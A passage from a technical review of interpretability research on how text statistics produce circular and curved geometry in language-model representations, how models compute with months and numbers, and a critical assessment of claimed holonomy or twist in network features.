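where σ is the width of the decline. The sum over n covers neighbouring years, since a text that mentions April and January may mean the January before or the one after. In the limit of many closely spaced dates, the nth pair of waves has the squared amplitude

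a_n² = 2σ / (1 + π²n²σ²).

With σ = 1, which is half a year, the first three pairs are:

| Waves per year | Squared amplitude | Radius relative to the first circle | Angle between neighbouring months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.184 | 1 | 30° |
| 2 | 0.049 | 0.52 | 60° |
| 3 | 0.022 | 0.35 | 90° |

The exact formula for twelve points gives slightly larger values of 0.189, 0.054 and 0.028. A plot of the two strongest components shows a circle. A three-dimensional plot adds one coordinate from the second pair, which rises and falls twice a year and bends the circle into a saddle. Researchers call this shape a "Pringle", after the crisp.

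### Years and places

A timeline has ends, so its matrix isn't circulant. For an exponential decline, Karkada and colleagues still found the eigenvectors in the limit of closely spaced years. These are again sines and cosines, apart from a constant that centres the cosines, but a whole number of waves no longer fits into the range.

With σ = 1, the first component is proportional to sin(2.03x) and the second to cos(3.29x) minus a constant. From one end of the timeline to the other, the first completes about two-thirds of a cycle and the second slightly more than one. Plotting one against the other gives an open loop. Later components oscillate faster and have smaller amplitudes. The squared amplitudes of the first three are 0.39, 0.17 and 0.08.

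To read off the year with a linear map, we have to build a straight line out of these waves. The slow waves give a rough version and the fast ones correct it. Karkada and colleagues proved a limit on the error for evenly spaced points on a scale that wraps around, provided that slower waves have larger amplitudes. In one dimension, with many points and the r strongest components, the squared error is at most about

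(6/π²) / (r/2 − ½)

as a fraction of the coordinate's variance. This is 12% for 11 components and 6% for 21. On a map, the limit shrinks only as 1/√r, so halving it takes about four times as many components.

They tested the rate on Wikipedia embeddings of the years 1900 to 2020, fitting each linear map to 60 randomly chosen years. The error on those 60 years fell as predicted, although a timeline doesn't wrap around as the theorem requires. The error on the remaining years peaked when the number of components reached 60, enough for the map to fit its training years exactly. A penalty on large weights removed the peak.

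The 48 contiguous US states are unevenly spaced, so no simple formula gives the eigenvectors of a matrix in which their co-occurrence depends only on distance. The researchers computed these eigenvectors numerically. The strongest components vary slowly across the map, and similar patterns appeared in Wikipedia embeddings, a text-embedding model and the language model Gemma 2 2B. For Gemma, the researchers left out the strongest component, which mainly separated states with two-token names, such as West Virginia, from the rest.

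### How well the symmetry holds in real text

Karkada and colleagues built their embeddings from 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia. The predicted curves for months and years closely match the shapes found in these embeddings and in Gemma's hidden representations. The theory correctly predicts the frequencies and relative sizes of the waves but usually not their overall scale. It assumes that M has no negative eigenvalues, but the real matrix has about as many negative as positive eigenvalues.

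The deviations have identifiable causes. The curve for years has kinks at the two World Wars, because Wikipedia covers those years so heavily that they aren't interchangeable with others. "May" lies off the circle in word embeddings because it is also a verb. Gemma splits years into digits, which makes its representations of 1735, 1835 and 1935 more alike than expected for years a century apart.

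In *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026) measured the symmetry in a Wikipedia sample of 17 million words. The average co-occurrence at each interval between months accounted for 87% of the variance in co-occurrence among pairs of months. After the best rotation within each plane, the predicted and actual positions of a month had an average cosine similarity of 0.96, compared with 0.35 when the month labels were shuffled.

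They also extended the theory from cycles to other groups. Suppose exactly one element of a group moves any given word in a family to any other, and applying the same element to both words of a pair doesn't change their co-occurrence. Then the embedding's coordinates are entries of the matrices in the group's irreducible representations. The sines and cosines for months are the special case where the group is cyclic.

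Their example of a noncommutative group comes from music. Transposition moves a chord up or down, and inversion exchanges major and minor chords. Together they form a group of 24 elements that acts on the 24 major and minor triads. In 371 chorales by Bach, a co-occurrence table required to be symmetric under the whole group had 19 free parameters and accounted for 82.2% of the variance. Requiring symmetry under transposition alone left 26 free parameters and accounted for 83.0%, so adding inversion lowered the explained variance by only 0.8 percentage points. The irreps predict two interleaved circles, one of major and one of minor chords, and the learned positions matched them with a cosine of 0.98.

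The match was 0.91 in ChordBERT, a network trained on chord sequences. But the researchers derived the prediction from the network's own Gram matrix instead of from chord counts, so the match shows that the hidden representation is nearly symmetric but doesn't show that the symmetry came from the training data.

For stars and other objects in the sky, the relevant symmetry group is the rotations of a sphere, and waves on a sphere come in sets of three, five and seven. Storan and colleagues found these sets in five of seven language models. Embeddings built from four astronomy books matched the true positions in the sky less closely, with an average cosine of 0.55, but the researchers say an ideal spherical model would do about as well with only the books' 131,000 tokens.

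### Erasing the evidence that months belong together

The circle does not come only from texts that mention two months together. Karkada and colleagues set every entry of M for a pair of months to zero, then computed 1,000-dimensional embeddings for a vocabulary of 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order, and their inner products closely matched the original values of the erased entries.

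The paper describes setting the entries to zero as removing all sentences in which two months occur together. The change is milder than that, because a zero entry means two months occur together as often as expected by chance. If they never occurred together, their entry would be −2.

The circle survives because other words also carry information about the season. "Ski" appears more often with "December" than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. Karkada and colleagues describe this with a hidden variable t, the time of year. Each word i has its own season t_i, and its probability at time t is

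P(i | t) = P(i)(1 + g(t − t_i)),

where g is largest at zero. If words occur independently once we know t, averaging over the year gives a co-occurrence that depends only on t_i − t_j. Translation symmetry then follows from the model and no longer has to be assumed.

With N seasonal words, the leading eigenvalues and the gaps between them grow in proportion to N. Erasing the months changes only 12 × 12 = 144 entries, however large N is, so it hardly moves the leading eigenvectors. The limited number of dimensions also matters because, under the theory's simplifying assumptions, an embedding with as many dimensions as words would reproduce the zeros too, and the circle would disappear.

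A smaller experiment supports this explanation. The researchers kept only the 12 months and 10 strongly seasonal words, again set the month pairs to zero, and recovered the order of the months. When they replaced the seasonal words with the number words "one" to "seventeen", they could no longer recover the order. Adding more seasonal words reduced the error faster than adding random words did.

### Context and deeper layers

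A word embedding has one vector for both meanings of "May", but a language model can use the surrounding text to tell them apart. When Karkada and colleagues gave a language model the word alone, "May" stayed out of place in every layer. In the prompt "The month of the year is May", the distortion faded from layer to layer. Their theory doesn't explain this change, because it describes a single fixed vector for each word.

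*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) studies how geometry changes between the layers of real language models. It reports that the average effect of attention over a large body of text correlates strongly with co-occurrence statistics. This may be why a theory based on word counts works for transformers.

Many language models represent numbers with Fourier components of periods 2, 5 and 10, which reflect decimal notation. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) finds these components in models of very different designs, but also proves that they don't guarantee that a linear probe can read a number's remainder modulo the period. For example, a coordinate that is 1 for numbers ending in 7 and 0 for all others has period 10, but it has the same value for 3 and 4. In the paper's experiments, transformers and linear recurrent networks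 had the same Fourier spectrum but different probing accuracy.

### Does the model read the circle?

A model's representations could form a circle because of its training text, even if the model never uses the circle to produce its answers. Researchers test whether the model uses it by moving a representation to a different position on the circle while the model is running and checking whether the answer changes accordingly.

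Engels and colleagues tested models on prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Llama 3 8B solved 29 of 49 weekday problems and 143 of 144 month problems, while Mistral 7B solved 31 weekday problems and 125 month problems. GPT-2 solved only 8 weekday problems and 10 month problems, although it also represents weekdays and months in circles, so having a circle isn't enough to do the task.

In Mistral and Llama, they found the plane containing the circle in the activations at the word for the starting day or month. They then moved the activation's position in that plane to where another day or month belongs, and replaced everything outside the plane with its average over all prompts. In the early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's entire activation with one from a prompt about the other day or month. When they moved the position to arbitrary places inside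 and outside the circle in Mistral, the answer depended mainly on the angle. The later layers therefore use the circle to determine the starting day. The experiment doesn't show that the model adds two days by rotating the position around the circle.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) studies ordinary addition. It describes the hidden representation of a number a using a itself and the sines and cosines of 2πa/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. The paper calls this a generalised helix because a increases steadily while the sines and cosines go round in circles.

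To test the description, they ran the language model GPT-J on an addition problem with one number changed and then inserted an approximation of the original number's activation. The scores below are the resulting increases in the original answer's logit.

| Inserted activation | Addition | Division by 5, rounded down | Multiplication by 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation | 8.34 | 5.48 | 7.86 |
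| Helix | 7.21 | 4.55 | 5.16 |
| Principal components | 6.13 | 5.24 | 6.65 |
| Polynomial in a | 3.09 | 4.55 | 4.84 |

The helix captures most of what the model uses for addition, but the principal components do better for the other two tasks. The number representations therefore probably have structure that the helix leaves out.

Kantamneni and Tegmark also found a helix for the sum a + b at the last token of the prompt. They concluded that the model adds numbers by rotating helices, as in the "clock" algorithm for modular addition. However, they couldn't isolate the step that combines the two helices, and the helix for the sum had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models they tested.

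### Llama adds months in base 10

A network trained on addition modulo 12 would use waves that fit into a cycle of 12. Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found in *Arithmetic in the Wild* that Llama 3.1 8B places the months on a circle but doesn't use such waves when calculating with them. Asked for the month six months after August, it treats August as 8, computes 8 + 6 = 14, and converts 14 to February.

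The strongest evidence comes from moving activations between prompts. Feucht and colleagues found small subspaces, at the last token around layer 18, that carry the result of each task. They copied the result of a month problem into an ordinary addition prompt. In over 60% of cases, the model output the sum, such as 14, or the sum plus 100. It never output a month. Month problems with sums of 3 and 15 gave different numbers, although the answer to both is March. A hidden representation based only on a cycle of 12 couldn't distinguish them. Conversely, copying the result of 6 + 8 into a month prompt produced February about as reliably as the model normally answers such questions.

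The timing supports the same conclusion. Llama combines the starting month and the number of months at layer 18, but a circle for the answer appears reliably at the last token only in layers 22 to 25, after the sum is complete.

Feucht and colleagues also found the neurons that do the addition. In layer 18, a group of 28 neurons (about 0.2% of the layer) write mainly to the subspace for the sum, in smaller groups with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. Switching off these 28 lowered accuracy on ordinary addition from 95% to 24%, while switching off all the other neurons in the layer lowered it only to 86%. The neurons that mattered for months and weekdays were all among the 28.

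This mechanism also explains some of the model's mistakes. Llama often gets "twenty months after October" wrong, but in 63% of tests on month problems that it answered incorrectly, the copied activation still contained the right sum. So the error often arises when the model converts a sum such as 30 back to a month.

These results are compatible with those of Engels and colleagues, who changed the circle at the starting month, before the model adds. The circle can store the input even if the model adds in base 10. The regularities of text may explain why the months form a circle, but they don't determine which group the model uses to calculate. Feucht and colleagues studied only one model in depth and only questions that count forwards, and didn't work out how the model turns 14 into February.

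### Moving along the circle

The circle can still affect the answer after the addition. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, steered Llama 3.1 8B from one answer to another at layer 28, along either a curve through the average activations for each day or month or a straight line between the endpoints. On the way from Monday to Thursday, the curve made the model favour Tuesday and then Wednesday. The straight line made it jump between days that aren't neighbours, and sometimes favour unrelated words.

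The table compares the two routes. The first row shows how well distances between activations correlate with distances between the model's normal output probabilities, and the second shows how far steering pushed the outputs from the normal ones.

| | Weekdays, curve | Weekdays, line | Months, curve | Months, line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with output distances | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.53 |
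| Departure from normal outputs | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.36 | 1.09 |

Part of this advantage is built in, because the curve passes through the average activation for each answer. In a second test that avoids this problem, Wurgaft and colleagues chose a smooth sequence of normal outputs and searched for activations that would produce it, without using the curve's location. The resulting paths matched the curve with an R² of 0.77 for weekdays and 0.75 for months, compared with 0.42 and 0.32 for straight lines.

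Models also differ in how much they rely on such circles. *Beyond the Readout* (2026) uses interventions to find the directions that affect a model's numerical answers, then ranks them by how closely they align with the visible Fourier circles. In Llama 3.1 8B, the best-aligned directions recover most of the effect of the whole set. In Gemma 4 12B, they recover less than half, and most of the effect depends on directions outside the circles.

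## Do hidden features twist like a gauge field?

An arrow at the North Pole points along the Greenwich meridian. Someone carries it, without ever turning it, down that meridian to the equator, along the equator to 90 degrees east, and straight back up to the pole. The arrow points forwards on the first leg, to the right on the second and backwards on the third. It ends up pointing along the 90-degree east meridian, a quarter turn from its starting direction.

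The rule for carrying the arrow from each point to the next is a connection, and carrying it along a whole path is parallel transport. The quarter turn is the holonomy of the loop. Curvature is the holonomy per unit of area for very small loops. A sphere has the same curvature everywhere, so the angle the arrow turns is proportional to the area inside the loop. This triangle covers an eighth of the globe and turns the arrow by 90 degrees, so one with a hundredth of that area would turn it by 0.9 degrees. A flat sheet of paper has zero curvature, so the arrow always comes back unchanged.

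If hidden features behaved like the arrow, carrying a feature direction from one input to another would give different results along different routes, and no single set of axes would suit every input. But an ordinary network already has a simple, flat connection, under which the route doesn't matter. The same hidden units respond to every input, so we can compare two activation vectors by subtracting one from the other. To show that features twist, we would therefore need a different rule for carrying them, and the strength of the evidence would depend on how well we could justify that rule.

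### Loops on a graph

Experiments use a finite set of points, so the connection consists of one matrix for each link between two points. Let T_vu be the matrix that takes vectors from the frame at u to the frame at v. The holonomy of a loop from u through v and w back to u is

H = T_uw T_wv T_vu.

If we change the frame at each point x by a matrix G_x, T_vu becomes G_v T_vu G_u⁻¹. In the product H, the factors for v and w cancel, so H becomes G_u H G_u⁻¹. If the matrices are rotations, H's rotation angles don't change. The factors cancel only because each matrix in the product starts in the frame where the previous one ended.

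Salahshour gives an example with three animals that each rotate the directions they receive from the others by a half turn. A direction sent from one animal to another and back returns unchanged because the two half turns cancel, but a direction sent around all three returns reversed. The animals can't remove this mismatch by choosing new zero directions, so they can't agree on a direction. They can still agree on an axis, because a half turn leaves it unchanged.

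Some of the matrices always depend on the choice of frames. In a connected graph with N points and E links, we can choose the frame at one point and then match each new frame to a neighbour that already has one. This turns N − 1 of the matrices into the identity. Each of the other E − N + 1 links closes one loop, and its matrix equals the holonomy of that loop. Salahshour notes that this is a standard fact and holds for any connection with invertible matrices.

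### Connections on surfaces and between weights

The gauge-equivariant networks of Cohen and colleagues use a connection on the surface where the data lie, such as a globe. To combine features from neighbouring points, the network first carries each feature into the frame at the central point and then applies its filter. The twist in this connection is exact, but it comes from the shape of the surface and is known before training, so the network doesn't learn it.

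The data themselves can also be a connection. Maruyama (2026) studies a learning task on a grid that wraps around in both directions in *Categorical Trace Loop Networks for Gauge-Randomized Holonomy Regression*. Each link carries a three-dimensional rotation, recorded in randomly chosen local frames. The network uses products of the rotations around loops because the individual rotations depend on the frames.

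Wang and Wang instead define a connection on the weights of a transformer. The weight settings that compute the same function form an orbit of the attention symmetry group. For generic weights, these orbits are the fibres of a fibre bundle, meaning they lie side by side like threads, one for each function. Any small change to the weights has a part along the orbit, which leaves the function unchanged, and a part perpendicular to it. The connection allows only perpendicular changes. They showed that the connection generally has curvature, so a network can pass through a series of functions, return to the first one, and end up with different weights.

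Gradient flow always moves the weights perpendicular to the orbit. Training on different data in turn can still restore a network's function but leave its hidden layer rotated, because the connection is curved. For a single ReLU unit, the connection is flat because w² − a² is conserved, so the weights return to their starting values whenever the function does. This kind of holonomy describes how weights move during training, not whether features twist from one input to another in a trained network.

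### Loops of images

Sevetlidis and Pavlidis proposed a way to measure twist between inputs in a paper at ICLR 2026, a major machine-learning conference. They start from a test image and choose 12 points on a small circle around it in the space of pixel values. For each step around the circle, they do the following:

1. Find the midpoint between the hidden representations of the two images.
2. Select the k inputs from a fixed pool whose hidden representations are closest to that midpoint.
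3. Find the rotation that best aligns a source cloud of these representations with a target cloud.

They multiply the 12 rotations to get H and report

h = ‖H − I‖ / (2√p),

where p is the number of features and ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The value is 0 if nothing turns and 1 if every direction reverses.

The problem lies in the third step. Let the rows of X and Y be the centred source and target clouds. The best rotation comes from the singular value decomposition

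XᵀY = UΣVᵀ, which gives R = UVᵀ.

The published algorithm uses the same neighbours and the same centre for both clouds, and sets X = Y. XᵀX is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues, so if it has full rank, U equals V and the best rotation, R, is the identity. This is true of every network, image and radius, so the exact value of h is always zero. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis use the same argument to prove that a linear network has no holonomy, but their proof doesn't use linearity.

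The reported numbers look like rounding error. In one test on handwritten digits, loops with radii from 0.001 to 0.02 gave values between 2.37 × 10⁻⁷ and 2.45 × 10⁻⁷. Repeating the same image at every point of the loop gave 3.08 × 10⁻⁷, more than any of the real loops. At this size, for a layer of 512 units, a typical entry of H differs from the identity by about 3 × 10⁻⁸. That is smaller than the gap of about 6 × 10⁻⁸ between numbers just below 1 in single precision, the usual format in machine learning.

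When Sevetlidis and Pavlidis chose separate neighbours for the two ends of each step, so that the clouds were no longer identical, h jumped to 0.222. They treat this as an error that shared neighbours prevent. Separate clouds do allow a rotation, but it is largely arbitrary because the points of one cloud have no meaningful pairing with those of the other. A better test might apply the same small changes to both images and align the network's responses.

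The other result is 2.99 × 10⁻⁴ for a small network with max-pooling, compared with 8.41 × 10⁻⁷ for one that is nearly equivariant to shifts. Sevetlidis and Pavlidis present this as a check against a known answer. But their error bound shows that small errors have a larger effect when the cloud hardly varies in some directions, and pooling may have produced such a cloud. The comparison uses only one image and one network of each kind, so it can't distinguish this explanation from real twist. They state that their algorithm matches the released code. Apart from the max-pooling value, the results with shared neighbours fit the algebra.

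Sevetlidis and Pavlidis also report that holonomy correlates with robustness. They trained 20 networks on CIFAR-10 photographs, five with each of four methods. They then tested the networks on images altered by a one-step attack designed to cause mistakes, and on images with blur or noise.

| Training method | h × 10⁷ | Accuracy, normal images | Accuracy under attack | Accuracy with blur or noise |
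|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 3.46 | 82.4% | 36.5% | 57.1% |
| Smoothed labels | 3.04 | 81.3% | 34.8% | 58.3% |
| Mixed images | 3.19 | 74.1% | 22.5% | 49.5% |
| Trained on attacks | 4.74 | 12.2% | 67.9% | 12.0% |

Across the 20 networks, h had a correlation of 0.81 with accuracy under attack and −0.79 with accuracy under blur or noise. After controlling for accuracy on normal images, these correlations shrank to 0.22 and 0.03, neither statistically significant. They shrank because the networks trained on attacks, which have the highest h, classify normal images little better than chance (10%), as the table shows. These networks are also more accurate under attack than on normal images, which is suspicious because an attack should make classification harder. One known cause is that the attack uses the correct label, so a network trained on such attacks can learn to read the label from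 the altered pixels.

A measure that consists of rounding error can still differ between training methods, because rounding matters more for clouds with weak directions and different methods produce clouds of different shapes. The correlations are therefore not evidence of twist.

### Loops of text in a language model

In *A Gauge Theory of Superposition*, Hossein Javidnia measures loops between groups of contexts in Llama 3.2 3B. The method works as follows:

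1. Collect about 200,000 activations at layer 16 from encyclopedia articles, web text and code, and sort them into 128 clusters.
2. Give each cluster a chart, which consists of the 32 directions in which its activations vary most.
3. For two neighbouring clusters u and v, take the activations whose two nearest cluster centres are u and v. Fit a linear map from their coordinates in chart u to those in chart v, and keep its rotation part, Q.
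4. Compute a second rotation, P, from the overlap of the two sets of directions, without using the activations.
5. Multiply the matrices PᵀQ around loops of clusters.

If h is the product around a loop and k = 32 is the number of directions, the reported score is

D = ‖h − I‖ / √(2k).

The average cosine of the loop's rotation angles is 1 − D². Random rotations have an average cosine near 0 and score about 1.

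The largest connected part of the graph had 90 clusters and 173 links, which gives 173 − 90 + 1 = 84 independent loops. Their mean score was 0.554. A loop with this score has an average cosine of 0.69, as if every direction had turned by 46 degrees. The mean score was 0.690 for Qwen 2.5 3B and 0.546 for Gemma 2 2B. In Llama, the mean score fell from 0.668 at layer 4 to 0.430 at layer 12 and rose again in later layers.

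Javidnia proves that after fixing the frames along a tree of links, the matrix on each remaining link equals the holonomy of the loop that link closes. The measurements agree to within about 10⁻⁶. This is the standard graph fact from earlier in this section and holds for any rotations, even random ones, so the agreement only checks the code. The empirical finding about Llama is the size of D.

That size depends on an arbitrary choice of axes. P and Q both go from chart u to chart v, so PᵀQ goes from u to v and back to u. The next matrix in the loop starts and ends in chart v, so the choices of axes don't cancel when we multiply these matrices. Suppose the charts are two-dimensional and the three matrices in a loop are rotations by 10, 20 and 30 degrees, so their product is a rotation by 60 degrees. The sign of each axis in a chart is arbitrary, and flipping one axis of the third chart turns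 the rotation by 30 degrees into one by −30 degrees. The product is now the identity, although the activations are the same. Multiplying the fitted rotations Q alone would avoid this problem.

The difference between P and Q on a single link doesn't depend on the axes, and in Llama its average size corresponds to a turn of about 23 degrees. But P and Q would agree if chart u contained everything about the activations that they share, so the difference comes from what the 32 directions leave out.

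Curved data can produce such a difference without any network. Suppose points on a sphere form three clusters whose centres are 40 degrees apart, and each chart is the plane that touches the sphere at its cluster's centre. If the first axes of two charts point from the first centre towards the second, a point halfway between the centres has coordinate 0.34 on the first chart's axis and −0.34 on the second's. The fitted map Q therefore reverses this axis, but P doesn't, because the planes are tilted by only 40 degrees. Each matrix PᵀQ is a reflection. The product of three reflections in a plane is another reflection, so the loop can't give the identity. Its score is 1, the same as for random rotations.

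Javidnia's main control replaces the charts with 32 random directions per cluster, which raises the mean score to 1.002. Random charts have almost nothing in common, so P and Q become unrelated and the score should be near 1. The control shows that neighbouring clusters share some of their main directions, but it doesn't establish that the remaining 0.554 is twist. Curvature or estimation error could produce the same score, and the control preserves neither. A better control would apply the method to artificial curved data or to an untrained network.

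Estimation error seems to contribute. When Javidnia removed the links with the least reliable fits, the mean fell to 0.456, though only 17 loops were left. The score otherwise stayed between 0.54 and 0.58 with different random seeds, with 64 to 256 clusters, and with 16 or 32 directions per chart. These checks show that the method is repeatable, but not that the score measures what it is meant to measure.

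### Paraphrases and layers

Grant and Wang (2026), in *Gluing Local Contexts into Global Meaning*, test whether moving to the next layer and switching to a paraphrase give the same result in either order. They build loops from pairs of sentences with the same meaning. The four corners of each loop are the hidden representations of the two sentences at two layers. They describe each representation by its coordinates along its layer's eight main directions, and fit one rotation R from the first layer's coordinates to the second's.

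They then compute what share of the differences along the links comes from loops that fail to close. Random differences would give 0.25. For 30 pairs of paraphrases, the share was about 0.0001 in Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, 0.001 in Llama-3-8B, 0.033 in Phi-2, 0.036 in GPT-2 and 0.079 in Llama-2-7B. Models with a larger share also tended to lose more facts when the researchers pushed their activations in random directions: Llama-2-7B kept 4.2% of its facts, while Mistral-7B kept 39.4%.

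The algebra again gives a simpler reason for the differences between models. If d is the difference between two paraphrases at the first layer, the sum around the loop is

d − Rd.

Grant and Wang note that only this difference from the identity contributes. The result therefore depends on how the main directions of one layer line up with those of the next, and flipping the sign of one direction in one layer changes it. If we first use R to map d into the second layer's coordinates, the sum is Rd − Rd = 0 for every model. The loops fail to close because the calculation adds vectors from two different coordinate systems. The link with lost facts may still be real, but it is based on six models and doesn't show that their features twist.

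### A network with learned rotations

These three measurements had to estimate a connection from activations. Grover and Bourgerie (2026), in *Do Sheaf Neural Networks Use Holonomy?*, studied a network that contains one. A sheaf neural network stores vectors at each node of a graph, and in this study they were two-dimensional. It also learns a rotation for each link, which it applies before comparing the neighbours' vectors. Multiplying the rotations around a triangle gives an angle that doesn't depend on the frames.

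A network's design can allow a structure, training can produce it, and the network's predictions can depend on it. These three claims are easy to confuse, but each needs its own evidence. The measurements on images and text clusters address only whether training produced twist. Neither study removed the twist to see whether the predictions changed.

The networks had to predict the number of triangles in artificial graphs with 100 to 160 nodes. Ordinary graph networks that only pass messages between neighbours generally can't count triangles. In the sheaf network, all three layers use the same rotations, so a signal can travel around a triangle and return to its starting node. In a simplified linear version, the signal returns from both directions with a total strength of

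2 cos θ,

where θ is the triangle's holonomy. This is 2 for a flat triangle and 1.41 for a twist of 45 degrees, so the network could use twist to tell triangles apart. But twist also has a cost. On a connected graph without twist, there is a two-dimensional set of signals on which all the nodes agree. A single twisted loop leaves only zero, just as the three animals could not agree on a direction.

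Training produced twist. The angle, averaged over ten networks, was 0.02 radians (about 1 degree) after training on 30 graphs and 0.78 radians (about 45 degrees) after training on 3,000.

Grover and Bourgerie tested whether predictions depend on it by replacing the rotations in the trained networks and leaving all other weights alone. The main replacement gives each node an angle that fits the learned rotations well, then sets the rotation on each link to the difference between its two nodes' angles. These differences add up to zero around any loop, so the connection is flat. The researchers also tried shuffling the learned rotations between links and removing all rotation. The table shows the average increase in squared error, on a scale where always predicting the average count gives an error of about 1.

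| Training graphs | Flattened | Shuffled | No rotation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| 100 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| 300 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 1.20 |
| 1,000 | 1.53 | 1.67 | 1.96 |
| 3,000 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 1.51 |

With 1,000 or more training graphs, every replacement made all ten networks worse, so the predictions depend on the learned rotations. But flattening a loop also changes the rotations on its individual links, and the rest of the network has adapted to those. The increase in error therefore doesn't show that the network uses the twist around triangles.

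Other results suggest that it doesn't. Among networks trained on the same number of graphs, flattening didn't hurt performance more in those with more twist (correlation −0.19, not statistically significant). Networks with more twist didn't count better either. Networks trained to sort nodes into communities, a task that doesn't require loops, developed more twist than those trained to count triangles. In random graphs where every node has exactly six neighbours, the networks developed some twist but did no better than predicting the average.

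The networks could also use shortcuts in the main task, because triangle counts in these graphs are largely predictable without knowing which nodes are connected. A linear model trained on 30 graphs reached an error of 0.053 using only the size of each graph and a summary of its nodes' neighbour counts.

Grover and Bourgerie also trained networks without rotations from the start. With 3,000 training graphs, these had a mean error of 0.179, lower than the networks with learned rotations, but this comparison used test sets of only eight graphs. On a common set of 200 graphs, the networks without rotations did worse, with an error of 0.636 compared with 0.583, though the difference was smaller than the spread between training runs. The task therefore does not require learned rotations, and any advantage from them is small. A trained network can still depend heavily on them, because its other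 weights developed alongside them.

An experiment to isolate the effect of twist would have to change selected loops without disturbing the messages passed along individual links. Grover and Bourgerie describe such an intervention but haven't carried it out.
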